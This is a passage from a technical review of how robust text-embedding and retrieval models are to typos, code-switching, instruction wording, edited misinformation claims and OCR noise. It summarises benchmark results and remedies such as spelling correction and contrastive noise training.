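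In PTEB, many embedding models lost 3 to 6 points even on English datasets they had mastered, with starting scores of 80 or higher. This may be partly because of how the tasks are scored. A change in the text may not be enough to alter a generative model's answer, but an STS score can change whenever two similarities swap order. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues limit their claim to classification and generation under mild changes, and the embedding results suggest that this limit is needed.

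### Two languages in one text

HTEB translates whole texts, but bilingual people often mix languages within a sentence, which linguists call code-switching. For *Code-Switching Information Retrieval*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) had bilingual researchers rewrite English search queries as natural mixtures of English with Chinese or Japanese, and a second researcher checked each rewrite. The documents stayed in English. The table shows the search scores (nDCG@10) for the Chinese–English queries on two collections.

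| Model | Arguments: English → mixed | COVID-19 research: English → mixed |
|---|---|---|
| e5-large-v2 (mainly English) | 42.5 → 22.9 | 66.6 → 50.4 |
| bge-m3 (multilingual) | 55.0 → 50.0 | 54.7 → 52.3 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B (multilingual) | 71.7 → 61.3 | 89.4 → 81.7 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B (multilingual) | 75.8 → 68.6 | 94.7 → 89.7 |

Multilingual training helped a great deal, and the larger Qwen model lost less than the smaller one, as on HTEB's Language axis.

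Some of the loss comes from tokenization. Zeng and colleagues added common Chinese or Japanese words to the vocabularies of two English models and built each new word's starting vector from those of its English translations. Averaged over four datasets, this recovered 62–69% of the loss for Chinese but only 35–41% for Japanese. They conclude that vocabulary is not the whole problem, though the result also suggests that it accounts for most of the loss for Chinese.

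To cover more tasks, Zeng and colleagues used a language model to build CS-MTEB, which mixes English with nine other languages in 11 tasks. The overall score of e5-large-v2 fell by up to 27%. Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B's score fell from 64.1 to 57.2 on mixtures with Chinese. Mixing languages in only a tenth of the text lowered its clustering score by 6.5 points.

The reranking results in CS-MTEB need checking before anyone relies on them. They come from one dataset of questions about Ubuntu, on which Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B fell from 63.1 to about 37 whichever of four languages was mixed in, and e5-large-v2 fell from 60.2 to about 26. HTEB uses the same dataset but translates whole queries, which should be harder for an English model than mixing in foreign words. Yet all-MiniLM-L12, a small English model, averaged 59.2 across HTEB's three axes, down from 64.0. Unless the other two axes raised its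 score, it scored at least 49 on the translated queries. A difference in test set-up could therefore explain the CS-MTEB figures better than code-switching does. Without reranking, Qwen's overall loss on Chinese mixtures is 3.7 points instead of 6.9.

### When only the instruction changes

Many recent embedding models take a short instruction along with the text, such as a request to represent a tweet for sorting by sentiment. The instruction is part of the input, so rewording it can change the embedding even when the text stays the same. PTEB and HTEB keep each model's instruction fixed, so they do not measure this effect.

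*One prompt is not enough* (Kostiuk and Enevoldsen, 2026) tested six models on 11 English datasets, with about 40 instructions per dataset. Language models wrote the instructions, which averaged eight words, and the researchers checked that they suited the task. For each model and dataset, the paper reports the standard deviation of the scores divided by the mean. This ratio was typically 2–6%, which is a standard deviation of about 1.4 to 4.2 points for a mean score of 70. It reached 30–45% for the BGE models on some datasets.

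Published scores usually come from one instruction, and for most of the models they were above the median score across all the instructions tested. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen point out that this can happen without bad intent, since a developer may report whatever worked best. Some published scores were too low, as with the BGE models, which on several tasks did worse with their default set-up than with almost any of the new instructions.

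Instruction wording can also change the ranking. When bge-large used its best instructions and the other models kept their defaults, it rose from fifth place to third. Any of the six models could come first if it used its best instructions and the others used their worst. No public leaderboard sets instructions that way, so the smaller shift is more realistic.

The largest model in this study had only about 0.6 billion parameters, and larger models may be less sensitive to instruction wording. If they are not, the wording also matters for close comparisons in HTEB. Without the Language axis, the top three English models are within 0.8 points of each other after transformation, and Frank and Afli chose the instructions partly from small trial runs. Repeating the test with several instructions per model would show whether the order of those three holds when the wording changes.

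## Search with misspelled queries and altered documents

Most embedding search systems are dual encoders, also called bi-encoders, which embed queries and documents separately. The system compares only the finished vectors, so the network cannot directly compare the misspelled "paryt" in a query with "party" in a document. A reranker, a slower model that processes the query and a document together, can make that comparison, but only for the few documents that the first search returns.

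### Noise in the query and noise in a document

An error in a query moves the query's vector and so changes its similarity to every document in the collection, whereas an error in a document changes only that document's similarities. If the query moves by a distance R, the guarantee described earlier requires two documents' similarities to differ by more than 2R. If one of the documents moves by that distance instead, they need to differ only by more than R.

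Queries are also much shorter than passages, so pooling dilutes an error in a query less. In MS MARCO, a large collection of web passages and questions from Bing's search logs, Li and colleagues count about 6 words per query and 56 per passage.

Errors in documents last longer than errors in queries. A user can retype a query, but a badly scanned page stays hard to find until someone corrects it and embeds it again. If a scanner damaged every page in a similar way, search may still rank the documents in the same order, for the same reason that uniformly noisy texts can keep their clusters. Damaged pages drop furthest in the rankings when the collection also contains clean ones.

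Altering a document can also remove the answer the searcher wanted. *RARE* (2025), a benchmark for systems that feed retrieved text to a language model, therefore treats a document's wording and the presence of the answer as separate dimensions. A page should drop in rank if it has lost the answer, but not if it is only misspelled.

### How nDCG@10 scores a ranking

The usual search score, nDCG@10, gives credit for relevant documents among the first ten results, with more credit near the top. If $\text{rel}_i$ is the relevance of the document at rank i, then

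$$\text{DCG@10}=\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{\text{rel}_i}{\log_2(i+1)},\qquad \text{nDCG@10}=\frac{\text{DCG@10}}{\text{DCG@10 of the best possible ranking}}$$

Suppose two documents are relevant, each with a relevance of 1, and the system ranks them second and fifth. They contribute 0.63 and 0.39, a total of 1.02. The best possible ranking puts them first and second, for 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, so nDCG@10 is 1.02/1.63 = 0.62. If a typo pushes the second relevant document from rank 5 to rank 12, the score falls to 0.63/1.63 = 0.39. It would be the same if the document fell to rank 500, because nDCG@10 counts only the top ten results.

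Some versions of the formula replace $\text{rel}_i$ with $2^{\text{rel}_i}-1$. The two are equal when relevance is 0 or 1, but the second gives extra weight to highly relevant documents when relevance has more than two grades.

### Misspelled questions in 2022

In an early study of this problem, *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings*, Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas (2022) trained a dual encoder built on BERT and tested it on MS MARCO and on Natural Questions, a set of Google queries with answers in Wikipedia. They altered each word of a question with a probability of 0.2, using random character edits, neighbouring-key errors or a dictionary of common misspellings.

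They compared standard training with three remedies. Data augmentation replaced about half of the training questions with misspelled versions. A contrastive loss pulled each question's vector towards those of its misspelled versions and away from those of other questions. The third remedy combined the two. For Natural Questions, the table gives the share of questions with an answer in the top five passages. For MS MARCO, it gives MRR@10 (× 100), which averages one divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, counting zero if none is in the top ten.

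| Training | Natural Questions: clean → typos | MS MARCO: clean → typos |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.3 → 49.5 | 28.1 → 15.1 |
| Data augmentation | 66.5 → 60.7 | 28.3 → 22.0 |
| Contrastive loss | 66.3 → 55.5 | 29.0 → 19.4 |
| Both | 67.5 → 62.1 | 29.1 → 22.8 |

With standard training, typos nearly halved the MS MARCO score. The drop was probably larger for questions that contained a typo, because at a rate of 0.2 typos per word, about a quarter of six-word questions have none. The combined remedy recovered about 71% of the loss on Natural Questions and 59% on MS MARCO, without lowering scores on clean questions. The same software produced the typos for training and testing, so the gain on other kinds of error could be smaller.

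A reranker could not have repaired all of this, because it only reorders the passages it is given. On MS MARCO, the share of relevant passages that appeared in the first thousand results fell from 93% to 74%.

The location of the typo mattered too. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas restricted typos to phrases that also appeared in the relevant passage, such as "president of the united states". Although fewer words could then be misspelled, the standard model's MS MARCO score fell further, to 10.5, and the score with the combined remedy was only 17.6. Losses were largest for words that were rare in the training questions. Names are often rare, and they often identify the right passage.

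The remedy did more than teach the model to ignore misspelled words. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas compared it with deleting those words and searching with the rest. Deletion worked nearly as well for unimportant words but badly for important ones. For important words, even the standard model did better with the typo left in. Some typos leave useful tokens intact. For example, WordPiece splits "robustness" into "robust" and "##ness", and the typo "robustnessd" only adds "##d".

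### Current models and one misspelled keyword

Newer embedding models handle misspelled queries much better, though not all do. Li and colleagues misspelled exactly one keyword of more than three letters in each query. The last column below is calculated from the clean scores and approximate losses they report for MS MARCO.

| Model | Clean nDCG@10 (× 100) | Loss from one typo | Score left |
|---|---|---|---|
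| Contriever | 40.7 | 42% | 24 |
| BGE-M3 | 38.4 | 17% | 32 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B, Linq, GTE | 43.7–46.0 | 6–12% | 38–43 |
| DIVER, ReasonEmbed | 31.4–32.3 | 27% | 23–24 |

Contriever, a BERT-sized model from 2022, beats BGE-M3 on clean queries but falls well behind it after one typo. The third row contains general-purpose embedding models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, all built on large language models. Size alone does not explain their advantage, because ReasonEmbed also has 8 billion parameters and builds on Qwen3, yet loses more than twice as much performance as they do. Its developers trained it for queries that require reasoning.

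On Natural Questions, whose queries average nine words in this test, Contriever lost about 24% and the gaps between the other models were small.

Typos now harm the best models less than changed words do. Replacing one word with a synonym lowered MS MARCO scores by 22–27% across the models, and paraphrasing by 13–20%. Some of the synonym loss comes from poor substitutions in the test. One printed example changes "when did the apple iphone se come out" to "when did the apple iphone se arriving out", which hardly preserves the meaning. The paraphrasing losses also depend on query length. They were only about 3% on HotpotQA, whose queries average nearly 18 words.

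### When a language model reads the results

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using documents that a search system has found. A typo in the question can impair both the search and the language model's reading of the question.

Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, tested the search and reading steps separately. They put neighbouring-key typos in 10% or 25% of the words in questions from two general datasets and a biomedical dataset. For the search step, they compared the embedding models BGE-base and Contriever with BM25. For the reading step, they gave three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters either no documents or only the correct ones.

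Typos greatly reduced the share of correct answers when the language models had no documents, but providing the correct documents mostly restored it, especially at the 10% level. A typo in a RAG system therefore does the most damage when it keeps the right document from reaching the language model.

In the search step, BM25 withstood typos better than the two embedding models, Contriever and BGE-base. A typo stops BM25 from matching the misspelled word, but the other words still match. In an embedding model, the typo also changes the vectors of the neighbouring words. The embedding models held up better than BM25 when the researchers padded questions with redundant phrases instead. Both embedding models are older, so the comparison may not hold for the general-purpose models that Li and colleagues tested.

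Misspelled queries can greatly reduce the accuracy of complete systems. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026) tested adaptive RAG, in which the system decides when to search. With Contriever and the language model Llama-3.1-8B, spelling errors lowered accuracy from 37.6% to 23.0% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions that require several facts, and from 27.6% to 17.6% on SQuAD, another question set. The average number of searches hardly changed (from 2.16 to 2.23 on 2WikiMultiHopQA), so the drop was not due to fewer searches. The figures do not show how much of the loss came from bad search results and how much from misread questions. The loss was smaller in a version that used a different method to decide when to search, whose accuracy on SQuAD fell from 16.4% to 14.8%.

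### Edited misinformation claims

Fact-checkers use embedding search to find out whether someone has already checked a claim, but social media users often reword claims as they pass them on. *When Claims Evolve* (Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) measured how often the search still finds the right fact-check for an edited claim.

They used six families of edit, most of them in a light and a heavy version:

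- casing: standard capitalisation, or the whole claim in capitals
- typos: spelling errors, abbreviations and slang, with few or many changes
- negation: single or double
- entity replacement: at least one name, or all of them
- rewriting by a language model, with few or many changes
- dialect: African American English, Jamaican Patois, Nigerian Pidgin and Singlish

GPT-4o wrote up to five versions of each edit except casing, and a second GPT-4o step discarded those that no longer suited the fact-check or did not sound like a social media post. The researchers checked 60 of the results. They agreed with every version GPT-4o had accepted, but GPT-4o had also rejected nearly half of the versions they considered valid. The remaining edits may therefore be easier than the full range of what people write.

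The test covered 12 search models, including BM25 and two embedding models that the researchers fine-tuned for the task. It used two datasets: CheckThat22, which matches 202 test tweets with short statements of checked claims, and FactCheckTweet, which matches 537 tweets with full articles. The metric was MAP@20, which averages a score over all claims. When a claim has only one matching fact-check, its score is one divided by the fact-check's rank, or zero if the fact-check is not in the top 20.

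The retrieval gap is the score on edited claims minus the score on the same claims before editing. These are the gaps in points (MAP@20 × 100) for nine of the models on CheckThat22:

| Model | All capitals | Heavy typos | Single negation | All names replaced | Jamaican Patois | Nigerian Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.0 | −15.0 | +0.5 | −12.4 | −6.7 | −5.0 |
| all-distilroberta | −35.4 | −13.9 | +1.8 | −5.4 | −11.4 | −6.6 |
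| all-MiniLM-L12 | 0.0 | −13.6 | +3.5 | −2.5 | −10.0 | −5.8 |
| all-mpnet-base | 0.0 | −8.4 | +0.2 | −9.8 | −7.5 | −8.5 |
| Sentence-T5-base | −15.8 | −7.1 | −21.4 | −5.7 | −8.2 | −5.5 |
| Sentence-T5-large | −9.9 | −5.4 | −27.2 | −5.4 | −3.4 | −3.2 |
| instructor-large | −4.5 | −1.7 | −4.1 | −2.5 | −2.5 | −4.1 |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | −0.6 | −0.5 | −1.2 | −1.1 | −0.9 | −1.2 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.9 |

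Small differences mean little here because, with 202 claims, a single fact-check that falls from first place to below the top 20 lowers the score by half a point.

The casing results follow from the tokenizers. The models with a gap of exactly zero ignore case, while all-distilroberta is case-sensitive and loses 35 points. Converting claims to lower case would be an easy fix.

Dialect is harder to normalise. Most of the smaller models lost 3 to 11 points on Jamaican Patois and Nigerian Pidgin, while most models lost less than 2 on Singlish. The two models built on Mistral-7B, SFR-Embedding-Mistral and NV-Embed-v2, lost at most 2.2 points on any dialect. Magomere and colleagues suggest that these models' larger size and the social media text in their training data explain this, but the experiment varied too many things at once to test either explanation.

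BM25 did badly on typos in this test, unlike in the RAG study. The typo edits also introduced abbreviations and slang, which probably left fewer intact words for BM25 to match.

The strongest models looked less robust on FactCheckTweet, where heavy typos lowered NV-Embed-v2's score by 3.0 points and replacing all names lowered it by 13.0. The second drop may be partly correct behaviour. Magomere and colleagues count changing "a Harvard study" to "an Oxford study" as an edit that keeps the fact-check applicable, but an article showing that Harvard published no such study would not settle a claim about Oxford.

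Reranking the first 50 results helped the weaker models but did not eliminate their losses. After reranking, all-distilroberta still lost 25.5 points under capitalization, and Sentence-T5-large lost 18.5 under negation. NV-Embed-v2's loss under single negation rose from 0.5 to 7.6 points, so the reranker itself handled negation badly.

### Why a negated claim can keep its fact-check

Suppose a fact-check finds the claim "The city has banned petrol cars" false, and someone then posts "The city has not banned petrol cars". A search system should return the fact-check for both claims because it settles both, but the verdict "false" applies only to the first.

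In fact-checking, the search should therefore return the same article for a claim and its negation. A person or another model should then compare the claim with the article to decide whether the article supports or contradicts it. An embedding that places a claim far from its negation helps with the second step but harms the first.

Sentence-T5 illustrates the conflict. Its larger version lost 27 points in this search. Magomere and colleagues attribute the model's losses to training on pairs of sentences that contradict each other, which taught it to push contradictions apart. The same training would help in a test of how well a model separates a sentence from its negation.

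Double negation can even help, because phrases such as "It is not true that" resemble the language of fact-checks. It raised all-distilroberta's score on FactCheckTweet by 10.5 points.

The study's own example of negation also shows how hard these edits are to label. It changes "Covid-19 is only as deadly as the seasonal flu" to "Covid-19 is not as deadly as the seasonal flu". Most readers would take the second sentence to mean that Covid-19 is less deadly than flu. If Covid-19 is deadlier than flu, both claims are false, so the negation doesn't change the verdict.

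### Three remedies for edited claims

Magomere and colleagues tried three ways to improve all-mpnet-base, a small and widely used model. They fine-tuned it on 1,195 tweets paired with their fact-checks. They also used distillation, in which they trained a copy of the model on about 71,000 pairs of claim variants to give an edited claim the same vector that the original model gave the unedited one. Finally, they had GPT-4o rewrite each claim in a standard form before the search, a step they call claim normalisation.

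The table gives MAP@20 for edited claims on CheckThat22, with the difference from the same claims before editing in parentheses:

| Model and remedy | Typos | Negation | Names replaced | Nigerian Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base | 0.68 (−0.08) | 0.74 (−0.04) | 0.66 (−0.10) | 0.65 (−0.09) |
| Distillation | 0.73 (−0.10) | 0.81 (−0.03) | 0.77 (−0.06) | 0.80 (−0.01) |
| Fine-tuning | 0.77 (−0.13) | 0.85 (−0.05) | 0.80 (−0.09) | 0.80 (−0.08) |
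| Normalisation | 0.78 (+0.01) | 0.79 (−0.01) | 0.75 (−0.01) | 0.73 (−0.01) |
| Fine-tuning and normalisation | 0.89 (0.00) | 0.87 (+0.02) | 0.87 (−0.02) | 0.86 (−0.02) |
| NV-Embed-v2, no remedy | 0.98 (0.00) | 0.94 (−0.03) | 0.97 (0.00) | 0.96 (−0.01) |

Fine-tuning raised the score on misspelled claims from 0.68 to 0.77, but clean claims gained more, so the gap between the two widened from 0.08 to 0.13. Normalisation nearly closed the gaps but barely changed the clean scores. Combining fine-tuning with normalisation gave high scores on both clean and misspelled claims. Adding distillation raised the score on claims with replaced names to 0.89, 23 points above the original model's. The gains of up to 17 points given in the abstract understate the largest gain in the table.

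These gains may be partly specific to the test, because GPT-4o both wrote the edits and rewrote the claims to remove them, and the distillation pairs came from the same procedure as the test claims. A second test used 721 new human-written claims from fact-checking organisations, without artificial edits. The original model scored 0.525 on these claims. Distillation raised the score only slightly, to 0.539, while normalisation raised it to 0.580, fine-tuning to 0.598, and fine-tuning with normalisation to 0.621. NV-Embed-v2 scored 0.640 without any of these remedies.

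Fine-tuning and distillation require embedding the whole collection of fact-checks again, but add no computation to each search. Normalisation leaves the collection unchanged but requires a call to a language model for every query. GPT-4o also refused to rewrite two claims on sensitive political or religious subjects.

### SAGE's altered document collections

SAGE alters the documents but not the queries. Goel and colleagues made 18 altered versions of each document in the 18 datasets of BEIR, a standard collection of search tests. Six versions use the edits from SAGE's ordering test. Another six have filler text inserted and the last six have text removed, in amounts of 15% or 50% at the beginning, middle or end.

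For each alteration, SAGE calculates the retention ratio of nDCG@10. It then combines the n ratios $x_1$ to $x_n$ with the harmonic mean:

$$H=\frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}1/x_i}$$

For ratios of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, this gives

$$H=\frac{3}{1/0.9+1/0.9+1/0.1}=\frac{3}{12.2}\approx 0.25$$

The ordinary mean is 0.63. Goel and colleagues chose the harmonic mean to penalise failure on any single alteration, but this makes the result hard to interpret. The best system scored 0.457, which they describe as retaining only 45.7% of its effectiveness. A system that kept 46% of its score under every alteration would have a harmonic mean of 0.46, but so would a system with 17 ratios of 0.9 and one of 0.05, which kept 85% of its score on average. The separate ratios would show which case applies.

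| System | Search score | Ordering score |
|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.457 | 0.243 |
| text-embedding-3-small | 0.426 | 0.011 |
| gemini-embedding-001 | 0.417 | 0.319 |
| voyage-3-large | 0.411 | 0.229 |
| embed-v4.0 | 0.389 | 0.070 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.280 | 0.163 |
| BM25 | 0.240 | 0.283 |
| ROUGE | 0.200 | 0.178 |
| Levenshtein ratio | 0.160 | 0.333 |

Text-embedding-3-small ranks last of the nine systems on the ordering score but second on the search test, while the Levenshtein ratio ranks first on ordering and last on search. Across all nine, the rank correlation between the two scores is −0.28, so the ordering score does not predict how well a system searches altered documents, even though the two tests share six edits. The search test does not compare noisy copies with summaries, and a document can move a long way and still be the best match for its query.

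The small differences among the embedding models are a poor basis for choosing which one to buy, because Goel and colleagues do not report the clean nDCG@10 values behind the ratios. A system with a higher search score may still find fewer of the right documents.

### Do altered copies crowd out the originals?

Goel and colleagues describe the altered collections in two ways. In the main text, they compare "each perturbed corpus" with the clean one, which suggests 18 separate collections. In the appendix, they say that the altered copies are added to the originals, making the collection 19 times as large. In that case, the copies would compete with the originals for the ten search ranks that are scored.

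Crowding could then lower the score even for a perfectly robust model. Suppose only the original of a relevant document counts as relevant, and every copy ranks directly behind its own original. The table shows where the relevant document ends up and what nDCG@10 it earns:

| Clean collection | One copy of each document added | 18 copies of each document added |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 (1.00) | Rank 1 (1.00) | Rank 1 (1.00) |
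| Rank 2 (0.63) | Rank 3 (0.50) | Rank 20 (0) |
| Rank 3 (0.50) | Rank 5 (0.39) | Rank 39 (0) |
| Rank 6 (0.36) | Rank 11 (0) | Rank 96 (0) |

With 18 copies of each document, one irrelevant document in first place is enough to fill the rest of the top ten with its copies. Counting copies of the relevant document as relevant would not help, because they would all rank below the irrelevant copies. A fragile model might even score higher, since noise would scatter the irrelevant copies through the ranking and free some places in the top ten.

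The published scores do not show which set-up Goel and colleagues used. All five embedding models score between 0.389 and 0.457, which could be explained by crowding or by one alteration on which they all do badly. A single combined collection would yield only one ratio per dataset, but the harmonic mean needs 18, so Goel and colleagues may have added one type of copy at a time. Crowding would then be milder, as in the middle column. If each altered collection replaced the original, there would be no crowding.

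Crowding occurs in practice, sometimes on purpose. Li and colleagues added 10 or 50 short documents to collections of millions, each optimised to lie close to a group of queries. When the attacker had full access to the model, embedding models built on large language models resisted the attack better than older ones. Documents optimised against one model were largely ineffective against the others.

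A test of robustness to document noise should keep the collection the same size, so that extra documents competing for places in the search results don't affect the score. Replacing each document with its altered version does this. To study a mixture of clean and damaged pages, a researcher can damage a random half of the documents and compare how often queries find the relevant ones in each half.

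## Making embeddings more robust

Developers can try to make embeddings more robust by correcting text before the model encodes it, changing the training examples or objective, or adding other methods to the search system. For each remedy, they need to know whether the gain carries over to noise that was absent from training, how much it worsens results on clean text, and whether the model also stops responding to real changes of meaning. Published tests check for this last problem least often.

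### Correcting the text before encoding

The simplest remedies are fixed rules that convert text to a standard form. One rule is to lower-case text, as suggested earlier for capitalised claims. Another uses a table of look-alike characters to replace a Cyrillic "а" inside an English word with a Latin one. These rules need no training, so they work wherever the fault occurs, but they have to cover documents as well as queries. They also need limits. For example, a rule that converts Cyrillic letters should apply only to words that mix the two alphabets, or it will garble ordinary Russian text.

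Spelling correction is riskier because the software has to guess the intended word. A simple corrector replaces each unknown word with the dictionary word at the smallest Levenshtein distance, which is the minimum number of characters to insert, delete or replace. It would change "hrose" to a word such as "rose" or "hose", which is one deletion away, rather than "horse", which is two edits away because swapping two letters counts as two. "The hrose is white" could then become "The rose is white", a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning, and the embedding model couldn't tell from the text that a word had been changed.

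Names, codes and rare terms are at risk even when the writer spelled them correctly, because they are often missing from the dictionary:

| Input | Possible "correction" | What the search loses |
|---|---|---|
| Tran (a surname) | train | The person |
| A1C (a blood test for diabetes) | arc | The test |
| aleph (a symbol in mathematics) | alpha | The meaning of the formula |

The last example comes from Chen, Varoquaux and Suchanek's *Imputing Out-of-Vocabulary Embeddings with LOVE Makes Language Models Robust with Little Cost* (2022). They also report that putting a spelling corrector in front of BERT lowered its accuracy on a standard set of film reviews by 0.5 to 2 points.

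A corrector can do better by weighing several candidates against the rest of the sentence. Selby, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Embeddings via Distributions*, give each candidate word w the probability

$$p(w\mid t,C)\propto e^{-d(t,w)/\tau}\;p_{\text{BERT}}(w\mid C)$$

Here t is the misspelled word, C is the rest of the sentence, d is the Levenshtein distance, and τ sets how quickly the probability falls with distance. The last factor is the probability that BERT gives to w in that position. In "The hrose galloped away", this probability is high enough for "horse" to outweigh the extra edit it needs compared with "rose". In "The hrose is white", the intended word remains in doubt, since roses are often white. Selby and colleagues therefore draw several corrected versions of a sentence, classify each one and average the results.

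They tested this on six text-classification tasks, using a RoBERTa model trained only on clean text. The misspellings come from social media. The averages below are calculated from their published scores.

| Treatment | Clean | 20% of words misspelled | 50% misspelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Nearest dictionary word | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Several weighted corrections | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

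Correction helped a great deal when misspellings were common. In ordinary writing, far fewer than 20% of words are misspelled, so the small loss on correctly spelled words could easily outweigh the gain. On film reviews, nearest-word correction lowered accuracy from 89.8% to 88.3% even when 20% of the words were misspelled. These figures are for classifiers and would differ for an embedding model, but the corrector would make the same mistakes.

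The best way to fix errors in scanned text is often to transcribe the pages again more accurately. *Retrieval or Representation?* (2026) examined why word-matching search does badly on visually complex and multilingual documents, and reports that improving the transcription alone closed most of the gap. Archives can rarely afford to process millions of pages again, so many correct the existing text with a language model. The organisers of HIPE-OCRepair, a 2026 competition in this task, warn that results vary by language and type of error, and that the models may invent text. In *Post-OCR Correction of Mixed-Script Uzbek Text* (2026), a byte-level model with deliberately cautious settings removed 36% of the errors but introduced 84 new ones.

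Running a spelling corrector before the encoder doesn't change the encoder's sensitivity to meaning, but the corrector can change the meaning of the text. Operators can limit the damage by exempting known names and codes from correction, and by searching with both the original and the corrected query.

### Training on clean and noisy pairs

Training can teach a model to handle noisy text directly. The main recent work concerns errors from optical character recognition (OCR), which turns an image of a page into text. *Cheap Character Noise for OCR-Robust Multilingual Embeddings* (Michail, Opitz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a French sentence and its German translation, which had a cosine similarity of 0.94. The similarity fell to 0.66 when the German text came from a scan of blackletter, the dense type of old German books.

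Their remedy is simple enough to describe in full:

1. Take a finished multilingual embedding model and 20,000 clean sentences.
2. Make a noisy copy of each sentence by replacing, inserting or deleting characters at random, affecting 5% of them.
3. Embed a batch of eight clean sentences and their eight noisy copies.
4. Calculate the similarities between the clean sentences and the noisy copies.
5. Adjust the model's weights so that each matching pair becomes more similar relative to the mismatched ones.
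6. Repeat until the model has processed every pair once, which takes about 20 minutes on one modest graphics processor.

An operator then has to embed the document collection again, because the model's vectors have changed.

To test the result, Michail and colleagues had the models pick the translation of a French or German sentence from five candidates. The four wrong candidates were close in meaning to the right one. The scanned candidates were text that an OCR program had read from images of print. The first kind of scan used blackletter for German and distorted print for French, and the second had black and white specks. The table shows the percentage of correct choices when the query was clean.

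| Model | Further training | Clean | Blackletter or distorted | Specks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gte-multilingual-base | None | 90.5 | 79.1 | 81.3 |
| gte-multilingual-base | Noisy talks | 93.1 | 83.4 | 83.5 |
| gte-multilingual-base | Clean news | 91.4 | 79.6 | 81.2 |
| gte-multilingual-base | Noisy news | 91.6 | 80.2 | 81.4 |
| multilingual-e5-base | None | 87.1 | 74.1 | 76.4 |
| multilingual-e5-base | Noisy talks | 89.7 | 78.7 | 79.9 |
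| multilingual-e5-base | Clean news | 90.7 | 76.3 | 78.3 |
| multilingual-e5-base | Noisy news | 91.1 | 78.6 | 78.6 |

Training on noisy transcripts of talks raised every score, but much of the gain also appeared on clean text. For gte-multilingual-base, the gap between clean text and blackletter shrank only from 11.4 points to 9.7, and the gap for specks grew slightly. The model improved at the task but became only a little more robust. With the same news texts, adding noise raised scores on scans by between 0.2 and 2.3 points.

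The talks seem to have worked better than the news because of how the sentences were paired. Each sentence from the talks was paired with a noisy copy in the same language, while each news sentence was paired with a noisy translation. When Michail and colleagues also used same-language pairs for the news, the results came close to those for the talks.

The gain carried over to real scans in another language. In *Adapting Multilingual Embedding Models to Historical Luxembourgish*, Michail, Raclé and colleagues (2025) had built a test from Luxembourgish newspapers. After further training on the noisy talks, gte-multilingual-base's score on this test rose from 83.8 to 88.0, even though that training included no Luxembourgish.

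More realistic training noise made this transfer worse:

| Training noise | Blackletter or distorted | Specks | Real Luxembourgish scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1 | 81.6 | 83.8 |
| Random characters | 82.2 | 84.0 | 87.9 |
| Simulated blackletter or distorted scans | 83.2 | 86.0 | 84.3 |
| Simulated specks | 82.8 | 86.1 | 82.8 |

Training on either kind of simulated scan helped with both kinds, probably because the same OCR program produced them all. The model may have learned that program's typical errors, which differed from those in the real newspapers. *How Robust Are Character-Based Word Embeddings in Tagging and MT* (2017), an earlier study of word tagging and translation, similarly found that training on noisy text worked best when the training and test noise matched, though it also helped somewhat with other kinds of noise.

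The effect of training on the noisy talks on clean-text performance varied by model. In STS tests that paired English with Spanish, Turkish or Arabic, it lowered the average score of gte-multilingual-base from 78.9 to 77.5 and raised that of multilingual-e5-base from 70.4 to 71.9. The translation test is also a partial check on meaning, since its wrong answers were close to the right one and accuracy still rose. But it doesn't systematically test negations or changed numbers.

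A follow-up paper, *A Recipe for Adapting Multilingual Embedders to OCR-Error Robustness and Historical Texts* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026), adds training steps for old spellings. It reports consistent gains on historical collections and comparable results on clean modern text.

Search companies have a source of real errors that archives lack, because their users often correct a failed query and try again. *Multilingual Semantic Retrieval for Apple Music Search* (2026) describes training on pairs of failed and corrected queries, which raised the share of searches with a correct result in the top ten by two percentage points. These pairs need filtering, because someone who fails to find one song may search for another. A model trained on that pair would learn to treat two different songs as the same.

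### How the contrastive loss separates texts

The adjustment in step 5 follows a contrastive loss. Suppose a batch contains B clean texts $x_1$ to $x_B$ and their noisy copies $x'_1$ to $x'_B$. Let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between noisy copy i and clean text j. Then the loss for noisy copy i is

$$\mathcal L_i=-\log p_{ii},\qquad p_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{B}e^{s_{ik}/\tau}}$$

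The shares $p_{i1}$ to $p_{iB}$ add up to 1. The loss approaches zero as the share of the noisy copy's own clean text approaches 1. As in E5's training, a small temperature τ magnifies differences between similarities. The Impresso research project released a model adapted in this way and lists its scale as 20, which means τ = 1/20 = 0.05.

The direction in which training moves a noisy vector shows what the loss does. For vectors of length one, and ignoring the correction that keeps them at that length, the direction is

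$$-\frac{\partial\mathcal L_i}{\partial f(x'_i)}=\frac{1}{\tau}\Big[(1-p_{ii})\,f(x_i)-\sum_{j\neq i}p_{ij}\,f(x_j)\Big]$$

The first term pulls the noisy vector towards its clean version, and the pull weakens as the match improves. The sum pushes the noisy vector away from the other texts, most strongly from those with the largest shares.

Suppose "The hrose is white" has a similarity of 0.60 with its clean version, 0.50 with "The cow is white" and 0.10 with a sentence about interest rates. At τ = 0.05, the three shares are 88%, 12% and about 0.004%. Training therefore pushes the noisy vector away from the cow sentence but barely pushes it away from the one about interest rates.

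This also shows how noise training can leave a model insensitive to negation. Batches of random sentences rarely contain "The horse is not white", so training rarely pushes the noisy copy away from it. If the batch did contain the negation, also at a similarity of 0.60, the negation and the correct sentence would each have a share of 47%, and training would push the noisy copy strongly away from the negation. Developers call such deliberately difficult wrong answers hard negatives.

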